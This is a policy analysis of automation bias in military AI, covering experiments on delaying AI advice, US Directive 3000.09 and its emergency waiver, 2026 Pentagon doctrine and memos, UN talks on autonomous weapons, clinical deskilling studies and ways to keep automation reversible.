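An interface can make people think for themselves by delaying its advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this with 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. The simulated AI advising them was right 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In three other versions, they had to do one thing before seeing the advice: answer on their own, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

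When the AI was wrong, people using these three versions followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people using the ordinary ones. They picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. People without AI got 49% of the same questions right, so delaying the advice removed only part of the harm.

Overall, people scored about the same with either kind of version (57% and 56%), and both beat having no AI (42%). If they did better when the AI was wrong but no better overall, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. A rough calculation from these averages gives an accuracy of 67% on those questions, down from 72%. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

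The three versions didn't differ reliably from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting or asking for advice. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement, only people who enjoy mental effort clearly benefited. The benefit may not extend to a reviewer at the end of a 12-hour shift.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* measured the cost in seconds. Participants used a set of rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens, sometimes with a countdown on the screen. With the countdown running, the 159 people in the first experiment produced these averages:

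| | Advice shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle | 39 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong or second-best | 56% | 42% |
| Score for accuracy | 72% | 75% |

Answering before seeing the advice took 17 seconds longer and reduced over-reliance, but the gain in accuracy was too small to be sure of. In the second experiment, 316 people worked either with a countdown throughout or without one. Those who saw the advice at once over-relied more with the countdown. This supports the claim that time pressure increases over-reliance, at least on puzzles that take effort to check.

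Someone who can judge an image at a glance won't need 17 seconds. Horowitz and Kahn's participants and the West Point cadets all gave a first answer within 10 seconds, before any advice appeared, so their studies already used the remedy of answering first. The cadets might have followed more wrong advice if they had seen the AI's answer first, as a battery's crew usually sees the label first.

### Confidence figures and explanations

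A statement of how confident the software is takes perhaps a second to read. *To Trust or to Think* included a version that displayed the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, but this worked no better than giving the explanation alone. The cadets' response to information about testing suggests that some people use such cues, but nobody in that study saw a confidence figure for an individual aircraft.

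A confidence figure may be more useful for deciding which labels to check. Suppose an operator has 30 seconds for 12 labels. Checking them equally allows two and a half seconds each. If the software marks three as doubtful, the operator can spend 10 seconds on each of those. The other nine then go through unchecked, so this helps only if the software is rarely wrong when its confidence is high, and an enemy will try to cause such errors.

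Explaining why the software chose a label may not help people spot its mistakes. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which explanations did not consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions, and sometimes made them accept more. Romeo and Conti's review, as Kahn and colleagues summarise it, found that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best got people to check the answer independently.

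An explanation usually supports the software's own answer. If the software labels a track hostile "because it is descending fast towards the battery", the explanation makes the label more convincing even if the track is a returning friendly jet. To catch the error, the operator needs to know something that counts against the label, such as that friendly jets descend along the same route.

### Software that questions the decision

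Jovchevski and colleagues propose two ways to prompt users to question a system's recommendations. A "reflection machine" is software that displays questions challenging the user's decision, such as why the system made the recommendation, what else could explain the data, or what the user may have overlooked. A "defeater" is a displayed reason to doubt the recommendation. It can cast doubt on the underlying data, as a notice that an image was seven years old would have done at Minab, or present evidence for a different answer.

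Better access to information doesn't help someone who sees contrary evidence and defers to the machine anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues think that having to answer a question makes it harder to keep deferring. Their argument is philosophical, though, and they don't report a trial showing that either tool reduces errors in military work.

They accept that a reflection machine could have biases of its own, but they think people are less likely to defer to it because it asks questions instead of stating facts. This is only partly convincing, since a question about a track's speed can draw attention away from its height. They also accept that people may start answering mechanically, and suggest varying the questions and requiring answers specific to the case. Too many defeaters could overload users or teach them to ignore every one. The driver in the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot,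 in 2016, had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

Jovchevski and colleagues concede that reflection machines have limited use when people must decide within seconds, and suggest using them earlier in an operation. A battery commander could answer the machine's questions while setting the criteria for automatic fire, when there may be an hour to think about which friendly aircraft would meet those criteria.

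### A second reviewer with separate data

In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students did no better than individuals, and at Minab several stages of review apparently relied on the same stale record. A second reviewer should help more if they have a different source of information. Heng suggests that inter-agency networks and partners who share intelligence could help limit the risks of relying on AI, and these might give a government such a source. This is a proposal, though, and the benefit will depend on how independent the sources are.

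Even a truly independent reviewer has a cost. Return to the battery with 100 hostile labels, five of them wrong, and suppose that each reviewer catches 60% of the wrong labels and mistakenly rejects 4% of the right ones. If either reviewer can block a launch, the results are:

| | One reviewer | Two independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft fired on | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Attackers let through | 3.8 | 7.4 |

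The second reviewer saves about one friendly aircraft and lets nearly four more attackers through. A mistaken veto of a planned strike on a building may only delay it by a day, so the same arrangement is much easier to justify there. A crew under missile attack might instead let the second reviewer object but leave the decision to the first.

### What fits into ten seconds?

The table combines the measured times with rough estimates for the remedies that nobody in these studies timed:

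| Remedy | Extra time per decision | Possible in a 10-second decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with failures | None | Yes, if the crew trained beforehand |
| Own answer first | 17 seconds for puzzles; perhaps 4 for a glance at a display | Only for quick visual judgments |
| Forced wait | 30 seconds as tested | No |
| Confidence figure | About 1 second | Yes, but the evidence for it is weak |
| One contrary fact on the screen | 2 or 3 seconds | Probably |
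| Question that needs an answer | 30 seconds or more | No |
| Second reviewer | 3 to 5 seconds if already watching; 20 or more if someone has to call | Only if already watching |

An operator with ten seconds could spend four on a first judgment, one reading the label and its confidence figure, and two on a contrary fact, which leaves three to decide. Adding a second reviewer would use up those three seconds. There is also no time to repeat the identification query if something looks wrong, so the operator has to decide in advance what to do when in doubt.

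When an operator has two seconds per decision, only preparation can help. Beforehand, the crew can practise with false labels, and a commander can test the firing criteria against the routes that friendly aircraft fly. Telling the operator to be more sceptical would do little, because there is no time to check whether a doubt is justified.

Staff who plan strikes on buildings have many more options. Even the overstretched reviewers in the earlier example had 3.6 minutes per target. A 30-second question about the age of the latest image would take about a seventh of that time, and would be worth asking if the reviewers could open a newer image.

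## What do the rules allow a commander to change in an emergency?

An American commander under missile attack can switch a battery to automatic fire without asking Washington. The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It exempts supervised defensive fire from its strictest review. Weapons that search for targets on their own generally need approval from three senior officials, but a fourth can waive that requirement in an emergency, and the directive sets no expiry date for the waiver. The directive also sets no minimum time for a human decision, so it does little to stop a shift to automation in practice.

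### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic criticised this version and its predecessor for leaving the term unclear.

The weapon must allow people to exercise judgment, but the directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and it bans no category of weapon. A commander who sets the criteria for automatic fire and then switches it on may have exercised all the judgment the policy calls for. The vague wording is useful in practice because a rule requiring personal approval for every launch would leave the battery in the earlier example unable to stop missiles flying at 900 metres per second.

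The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank doesn't, so a drone set to attack any tank of a certain model is an autonomous weapon.

This definition doesn't cover how the operator selects the target. An operator who approves a label in two seconds has still selected the target, so an effective shift leaves the weapon in the same category and triggers no review. The directive requires the armed services to certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment, and it lists faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of failure. But it never mentions automation bias, and the only bias it names is unintended bias in the AI.

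The directive applies only to weapons, so it probably does not cover software such as Maven that only proposes targets, though Kahn reads US policy more broadly.

### Limits on time, area and switching off

Testing and training have to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area its commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do so must stop the engagement or get further input from the operator. A drone that has lost its radio link can't get that input, so it has to stop.

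The directive sets no numerical limits on search time or area. One commander might let a drone search a square 10 km across for 20 minutes, and another might allow a square 50 km across and five hours. The second drone would search 25 times the area for 15 times as long, so it would have more chances to encounter something its designers didn't expect. Both orders could comply if tests had shown that the drone works properly under those conditions and stays within its limits.

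The controls must also make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. They must display the system's status and give trained operators clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, controls like these might have prevented it, because the tactical director didn't realise that readying the launchers would make one fire. But these requirements apply to designers, and the directive doesn't tell a commander when to switch automatic fire off, so a battery could be left in that mode for months in a long crisis.

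### The senior review and its waiver

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it is put into operational use. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. For the second approval, the officials check that realistic tests have taken place, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that someone will monitor it for changes that could cause failures.

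Supervised weapons don't need this review if they engage "materiel" targets (equipment) to defend a base or a crewed vehicle against a saturation or time-critical attack. The exemption also covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles. The directive doesn't specify whether a piloted aircraft counts as materiel, which would matter in a case like the Tornado.

Here is how the directive would treat some changes that a commander might want in a war:

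| Change | Senior approval needed |
|---|---|
| A battery defending a base goes from manual approval to supervised automatic fire against missiles | None |
| An operator has two seconds per approval instead of a minute | None |
| Advisory software proposes ten times as many buildings | None, because the software is not a weapon |
| A commander wants to send a defensive weapon out to find and attack targets by itself | Senior review or a waiver |
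| Engineers give an approved autonomous weapon a substantially different set of targets | New senior review or a waiver |

Even when a change needs no senior approval, commanders must follow their rules of engagement and use each weapon in line with its testing and its operators' training.

Only the Deputy Secretary of Defense can grant the waiver, in "cases of urgent military need" and at the request of the Vice Chairman or one of the three under secretaries. A regional commander would have to persuade one of these four officials to ask. The waiver covers the senior review, but not the separate duties to test the weapon, train its operators and have lawyers examine it. However, the senior reviewers confirm that this work has happened, so a waiver removes an important check on it.

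The directive doesn't define urgent need or require anyone to review the weapon once the emergency is over. A waiver granted in the first week of fighting could therefore outlast the war.

It isn't clear how often officials have used this route. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or any that did had received a waiver. When civil society groups asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

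### New doctrine, but no new directive in public

In April 2026 the US military revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report. A new chapter describes a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the person from "in the loop" to "on the loop". According to the chapter, the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

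The same doctrine warns that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. The warning is sensible, but monitoring doesn't guarantee useful oversight, because an operator may have only eight seconds to check 12 tracks.

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This doesn't contradict a chapter about the future, but it's hard to reconcile with Patriot's automatic mode, in which a person can only stop a launch, unless the critical decision is switching the mode on. In another statement, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the department cited Directive 3000.09 for the claim that a human has always been in the loop. The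 directive doesn't use that phrase, and it provides for weapons that engage targets without further human action.

The NOTUS statement also makes the operator and the chain of command responsible for the lawful use of AI, but that responsibility doesn't give an operator more time to check a label.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update its policy on autonomous weapons and told it to review the policy every year. No replacement for the 2023 directive seems to have been published by late November, though the Pentagon could have issued one quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The update's changes are therefore not yet known.

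A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked what would offset those risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment. His office lists further questions, including how the update would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon had studied adversaries' efforts to cause it deliberately. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

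Suppliers can also limit how commanders use their technology. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as "unprecedented coercive actions". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Deputy Secretary's waiver wouldn't override a contract term, so the company's safeguards could have restricted commanders even in an emergency.

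### The counter-drone memo

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to get counter-drone weapons to troops faster. According to ExecutiveGov, the memo says commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. When tests show low or manageable risk, officials will give interim, conditional or time-limited approval while the longer paperwork continues. Lawyers should normally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

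The memo changes how quickly units get these systems, but not when they may fire them. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* carries the Pentagon's announcement, which states that existing policies on operational use stay the same. A base commander might therefore receive a new interceptor months earlier but still need the same authority to use it.

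Treating delay as a risk makes sense because waiting can also lead to deaths. Suppose a base has a 2% chance each month of a serious drone attack, and a new system would stop half of such attacks. Waiting three months for more tests then adds about three percentage points to the risk of a successful attack. But suppose one system in ten has a hidden flaw that gives it a 5% chance of hitting a friendly aircraft during those months. Using the system early then adds half a percentage point to the risk of hitting a friendly aircraft, so waiting is better only if losing the aircraft would be more than six times as bad as a successful attack. If the monthly chance of attack is only 0.2%, waiting adds just 0.3 points to the risk of a successful attack and is better even if the two losses are equally bad.

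The memo puts more pressure on officials who refuse than on those who agree. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that leads the counter-drone effort. If an official doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that under a version dated 5 November, officials must record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". The published accounts mention no duty to justify an approval. An official with slight doubts may therefore approve a request to avoid the paperwork, much like an operator who has to explain only rejected labels. Time limits help a little, because someone has to decide again when an approval expires. The directive's waiver doesn't require this.

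### Britain considers dropping a stricter rule

British defence officials are considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). That requirement is stricter than the American directive, which lets an approved weapon choose its own targets. One official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries are having similar debates.

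The official may be right about adversaries, but Britain wouldn't necessarily be safer without the rule, since skipping the human check helps mainly in missile defence and when a drone loses its link. Britain could keep the rule for planned strikes and make exceptions for those two cases.

### What the international texts cover

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched, calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding.

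The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, governments agreed on basic elements of a definition in September 2026. They then met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do next. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control.

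That proposal failed. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that governments instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so even a large majority can't adopt a treaty if other states object.

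Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the agreement to extend the talks a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Campaigners quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) called the mandate "watered-down". Both views are reasonable, but the agreement to extend the talks does not require commanders to change anything they do.

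Press accounts of the November meeting focus on human control and unpredictable weapons, and don't mention automation bias. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not address much of automation bias, because it could leave out software that only advises a person.

### Discretion or fixed prohibitions?

The military case for discretion is that nobody can predict every emergency, and a rule written after one accident may work badly in the next attack. For example, the Air Force's restriction on Patriot in 2003 protected friendly aircraft but largely gave up a defence against ballistic missiles. Directive 3000.09 allows for this trade-off by defining minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still completing the mission, not as never engaging targets.

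One argument for fixed prohibitions is that officials may wrongly decide that there is an emergency. The official who can waive the review belongs to the organisation that wants the weapon, and may be frightened and short of time. Coady's objection to Walzer, that leaders will claim supreme emergency too often, also applies to claims of urgent military need. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, adds that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable in a way that bullets aren't. If so, even an official who judges the emergency correctly may misjudge what the weapon will do.

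Whether waivers save lives overall depends on how often officials are right about emergencies. Suppose using an unreviewed weapon saves a net 50 lives when the emergency is real and loses 10 when it isn't. If three out of ten claimed emergencies are real, ten waivers save 150 lives and lose 70. If only one is real, they save 50 and lose 90, so a ban would have been better. Waivers save more lives than they lose if more than one in six claimed emergencies is real. That share would have to be much higher if a mistake could start a war. Outsiders can't check the actual share because the Pentagon doesn't publish a record of waivers.

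Governments could prohibit some uses and leave others to commanders' discretion. The ICRC proposes banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricting the rest. Automatic fire against incoming missiles could remain lawful under that proposal, and the American directive already exempts it from senior review. The two sides disagree more about weapons sent out to find soldiers. A drone that hunts supply trucks is harder to classify, because it targets a vehicle but will usually kill the driver.

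A government that expects to be destroyed might break a ban, but if it had obeyed the ban in peacetime, its forces might have neither the banned weapon nor crews trained to use it. This protection is weaker when autonomy is mostly software. Directive 3000.09 requires tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms to correct mistakes. The same capability could make it easier to add a prohibited mode in the first days of a war.

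## Why is a wartime shift hard to undo?

A crew can switch off automatic fire in seconds, but the army may need months or years to go back to working by hand. By then the crew may be out of practice, the headquarters may have moved its analysts to other jobs, and the enemy may have built bigger attacks to overwhelm the automated defence. Emergency orders can also stay in force because nobody cancels them. Experiments and clinical studies provide some evidence about lost awareness and skill, but the evidence for the other obstacles is mostly a few historical cases and arguments about how organisations behave.

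### Taking over from a machine that has failed

People who only watch a machine tend to lose track of the situation it is handling. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied people doing a navigation task with the help of an expert system, software that applies an expert's rules. After the software failed, people decided more slowly, and this slowdown was associated with a poorer grasp of the situation. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the software was working.

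Endsley later became the US Air Force's chief scientist, and that office's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) describes how people are slow to notice that automation has failed and then slow to work out what is wrong. It attributes both delays to displays that give little feedback, the switch from active work to passive watching, and long periods of monitoring, since vigilance can drop after as little as 30 minutes. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites older laboratory work in which people removed from control reacted more slowly and less accurately.

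In the earlier example, a crew had 63 seconds to decide about the missiles, enough time for one operator to make six approvals. If automatic fire fails just as the missiles appear, and the operator needs 20 seconds to work out which tracks are which, there is time for only four. A crew that changes mode on a quiet night can study the display for ten minutes first, so lost awareness is mainly a problem when the change is sudden. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) adds that people become less likely to take over successfully as the automation becomes more reliable. More reliable automatic fire would therefore make sudden takeovers rarer, but crews would handle them worse.

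### Do people lose the skill?

A lost skill takes longer to rebuild than lost awareness, which can return in minutes. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths, and the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of almost 28 years.

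The study has serious weaknesses. Poland suspended its screening programme during the second period, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors or different patients could explain part of the fall. Doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, no better than they had done before they had AI. A review of 20 randomised trials had found that AI adds about eight percentage points to the detection rate, so something besides lost skill may have lowered detection both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change, so there is no sign that the doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

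*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

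| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. But the result for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall of up to about five percentage points.

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, a unit whose software works only on some days might have more trouble than one that gives it up altogether. But AI hadn't helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have relied on it much.

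Only part of this applies to combat. The doctors still examined the bowel themselves when the AI was on, whereas a crew on automatic fire might not identify a single track by hand for months, and could lose more skill. But a crew under attack has a stronger reason to concentrate than a doctor on a routine day. The studies make it plausible that skilled people can get worse within months, but an army can't use them to predict how much worse its crews will get.

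War also removes the people who have the skill. If 40% of a battery's operators leave each year through casualties and transfers, only 36% of those who once worked by hand remain after two years and 22% after three. Their replacements may have no skill to recover, having never learned to identify tracks without the software.

### Fewer people and bigger plans

Before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to run targeting with 20 people. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 study by Probasco, report that the corps performed about as well as the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which needed more than 2,000 support staff.

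On a literal reading of the figures, the army would need about 1,980 more people to return to the old method and keep the same output. If its schools could train 300 extra analysts a year, that would take more than six years. Otherwise, it could keep the 20 people and accept less output, perhaps a hundredth as much if output depends only on staff numbers.

Working without Maven again would probably take fewer than 2,000 people, because computers and networks have improved since 2003 in ways that have nothing to do with AI. A modern headquarters might need 500, which is still 25 times its present staff. The comparison also doesn't include how many wrong targets each cell approved, so it can't show that the 20 people did the work as well as the 2,000.

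Other parts of the army come to depend on the higher output too. If the headquarters in the earlier example wanted back the 15 reviewers it had reassigned, it would have to take them from offices that now rely on them. Planners may also have assigned aircraft and munitions expecting 1,000 targets a day.

ARI similarly argues that procurement programmes gain supporters, units come to depend on the systems they have, and doctrine adapts to what the equipment can do. It concludes that Congress should set limits before the Pentagon fields more systems. The argument is plausible because contractors and officers have careers and income at stake, but ARI supports it by reasoning alone, without counting how many programmes survived or ended.

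### Is Autonomous Warfare Command a permanent commitment?

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for a US Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. In July he had already ordered the creation of a direct-reporting portfolio manager for unmanned systems, as Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reports. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November with these target dates:

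- **4 December 2026:** direct the armed services on career fields and ratings for robotics.
- **31 December 2026:** confer with Congress on the powers the command would need.
- **7 January 2027:** nominate a commander.
- **1 October 2027:** reach initial operational capability.

The career fields may do the most to make the change last. Soldiers who train in robotics and expect promotion in that field have a personal reason to oppose closing it, and so do the officers above them. A law establishing the command would also make the change harder to undo, because a later defence secretary couldn't repeal it alone.

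But a permanent drone command wouldn't necessarily make automated decisions permanent. The mission statement Vincent quotes is about building and sustaining "unmanned capabilities", and a person can fly an unmanned aircraft and approve every shot. The command could expand while automation in target selection stayed the same or even fell.

The United States has also closed military commands. It abolished its Joint Forces Command in 2011, and it closed its Space Command in 2002 before re-establishing it in 2019. The new command is meant to last, but it doesn't fully exist yet, so it is too early to say how hard it would be to undo. Setting up a unified combatant command requires legislation. If Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. This would be quicker, but a successor could withdraw the powers just as quickly.

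### An enemy that has adapted

Returning to the old level of automation may not restore the old level of safety. Suppose an enemy fires four missiles at a time, and one operator can approve engagements against all four, so none get through. The battery then switches to automatic fire, and the enemy starts firing twelve at a time. If the battery returns to manual approval, the operator can handle only six, and the other six get through.

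Russia has turned to jet-powered drones in Ukraine, so a defender who went back to the methods of 2024 would face faster drones than those methods had to stop. Each side may also fear being slower than the other, as in the assurance game described earlier.

There is good evidence that enemies adapt, but much less that their adaptation has stopped an army from reducing automation. In none of the cases covered so far did a commander want to return to manual approval but decide against it because of what the enemy had built. The effect also depends on the task. An enemy's faster missiles give a defender no reason to review buildings as targets more quickly, so a headquarters that spent longer on each planned strike would attack more slowly but wouldn't leave its own troops more exposed to those missiles.

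Adaptation can also favour people, since an enemy can learn to fool the software. The Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist counts human unpredictability as a significant advantage in war. A battery that sometimes switched back to manual identification would be harder for an enemy to study, provided the crew had time to identify targets themselves.

### Do emergency measures outlast emergencies?

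In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs made the best-known argument that wartime changes outlast the war. He argued that the American government expanded in bursts during wars and depressions. After each crisis it shrank, but not to the size and reach it would have had without the crisis. He compared this to a ratchet, which turns easily in one direction and catches in the other. New agencies and the people who benefit from them defend the change, and the public gets used to it.

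Higgs was interested in the government's powers as well as its spending, and powers can remain after spending falls. US federal spending was about 10% of national output in 1940, more than 40% in 1944 and less than 12% in 1948, so most of the wartime increase disappeared within a few years. A legal power can remain in law without funding until someone wants to use it. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act for the First World War, and President Roosevelt used it in 1933 to close the country's banks in peacetime.

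The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule objected in "Accommodating Emergencies" (2003) that supporters of the ratchet argument about civil liberties hadn't identified a mechanism that works in only one direction. Inertia can protect an old restriction as well as a new power, and people sometimes react against wartime excesses by strengthening rights. The argument is also hard to test, because nobody can observe how a government would have grown without the war. Sweden stayed neutral in both world wars and still built one of the world's largest welfare states.

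Patriot's history fits the ratchet argument fairly well, since automatic mode went from discouraged to the default after crews used it under pressure in the Gulf War. But the Army may have concluded that the mode worked. From outside, an emergency measure kept because it works looks the same as one kept out of habit. Telling them apart requires knowing whether anyone re-examined the evidence after the emergency. The Army's confidence after the war, despite reports of close calls, gives some reason to doubt that it did.

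A waiver under Directive 3000.09 could plausibly outlast the emergency that prompted it, because it stays in force unless someone acts to end it, but outsiders can't tell whether any waiver has done so.

### Armies that went back

Patriot and Aegis crews can change modes as the threat changes, and some automation returns control by itself. The F-16 fighter has a system that takes over at the last possible moment before the jet would hit the ground, pulls up and returns control to the pilot with the wings level. The pilot is without control for only moments and has little chance to lose the skill of flying.

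A quick change of settings can still go wrong, as it did in the F/A-18 shootdown if Hawley's account is right. The Air Force's restriction on Patriot afterwards shows that even a default setting can be changed quickly after a visible disaster.

Armed forces have given up much bigger practices when they could manage without them. Armies used poison gas heavily in the First World War, but the main powers in Europe didn't use it against each other on the battlefield in the Second. They had large stocks, so each side could retaliate if the other used gas. From 1961 the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. It stopped in 1968 after one crashed in Greenland, and by then it had missiles on land and at sea that could survive an attack. A battery facing missiles travelling at 900 metres per second has no comparable substitute for automatic fire.

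### Which shifts reverse easily?

How hard a shift is to undo depends mostly on what else changed along with the setting. The times below are rough guesses:

| Shift | What going back requires | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| A battery uses automatic fire during one attack | A change of mode and a look at the display | Minutes |
| The same battery stays on automatic fire for a year | Practice in identifying tracks by hand | Weeks |
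| A busy operator approves each label in two seconds | Fewer tracks or more operators | Hours, if anyone notices |
| A headquarters moves 15 of its 20 reviewers elsewhere | Their return from other work | Weeks or months |
| A cell of 20 replaces one of 2,000 | Recruiting and training hundreds of analysts | Years |
| Congress creates a command and the services build careers around it | A new law and new jobs for its staff | Years |

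The two-second approvals need no new law and, at least at first, no retraining. They may still last longer than automatic fire, because nobody may notice that anything has changed. If the headquarters then plans its staffing around one operator handling that many tracks, the informal shift becomes as hard to reverse as a formal one.

The longer times assume that the army wants to keep its wartime output. An army that accepts a lower output can go back much sooner. In the earlier example, the five remaining reviewers could return to 14.4 minutes per target the next morning if the headquarters sent them 250 targets a day instead of 1,000.

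## How can a move to higher automation be kept reversible?

Automatic fire is hard to give up partly because crews get out of practice and nobody cancels the order that started it. Many such problems are easier to deal with before the switch than after it. A commander can state in the order that starts automatic fire when it will end, and can train the crew to fight without it. Experiments support parts of this approach, though most used students on simplified simulators.

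### Three abilities

Reversibility requires three separate abilities. The operator must be able to stop the weapon at once. The crew must be able to return to the lower level of automation and still fight. Afterwards, someone must be able to withdraw the authority to fire automatically, so that the next crew doesn't inherit it.

An army can stop an automated weapon or withdraw its authority without restoring a workable manual alternative. As Hawley describes it, putting the Patriot launchers on standby in 2003 stopped the batteries but did not return them to manual mode. The Air Force's restriction after the F/A-18 shootdown withdrew the batteries' authority but left the crews no workable way to fight ballistic missiles.

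No procedure can reverse a strike once it has happened. A Patriot operator can abort a mistaken launch while the interceptor is in flight, but if the flight takes 20 seconds, an operator who recognizes the mistake any later can only keep the battery from making another one.

The nuclear industry has an easier version of this problem. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US nuclear regulator, describes a General Electric reactor design in which operators choose manual, semi-automatic or automatic control for normal operation. If something abnormal happens, such as an emergency shutdown, the system returns to manual. This default is sensible for a reactor that is already shutting down, but an air defense battery that returns to manual in the middle of an attack may let missiles through.

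### Who should change the level?

*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a US Army review (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes two ways of changing the level of automation during a task. The operator changes it in adaptable automation, while in adaptive automation the system changes it by itself, for example because sensors suggest that a pilot is overloaded. O'Hara and Higgins use "adaptive" for both.

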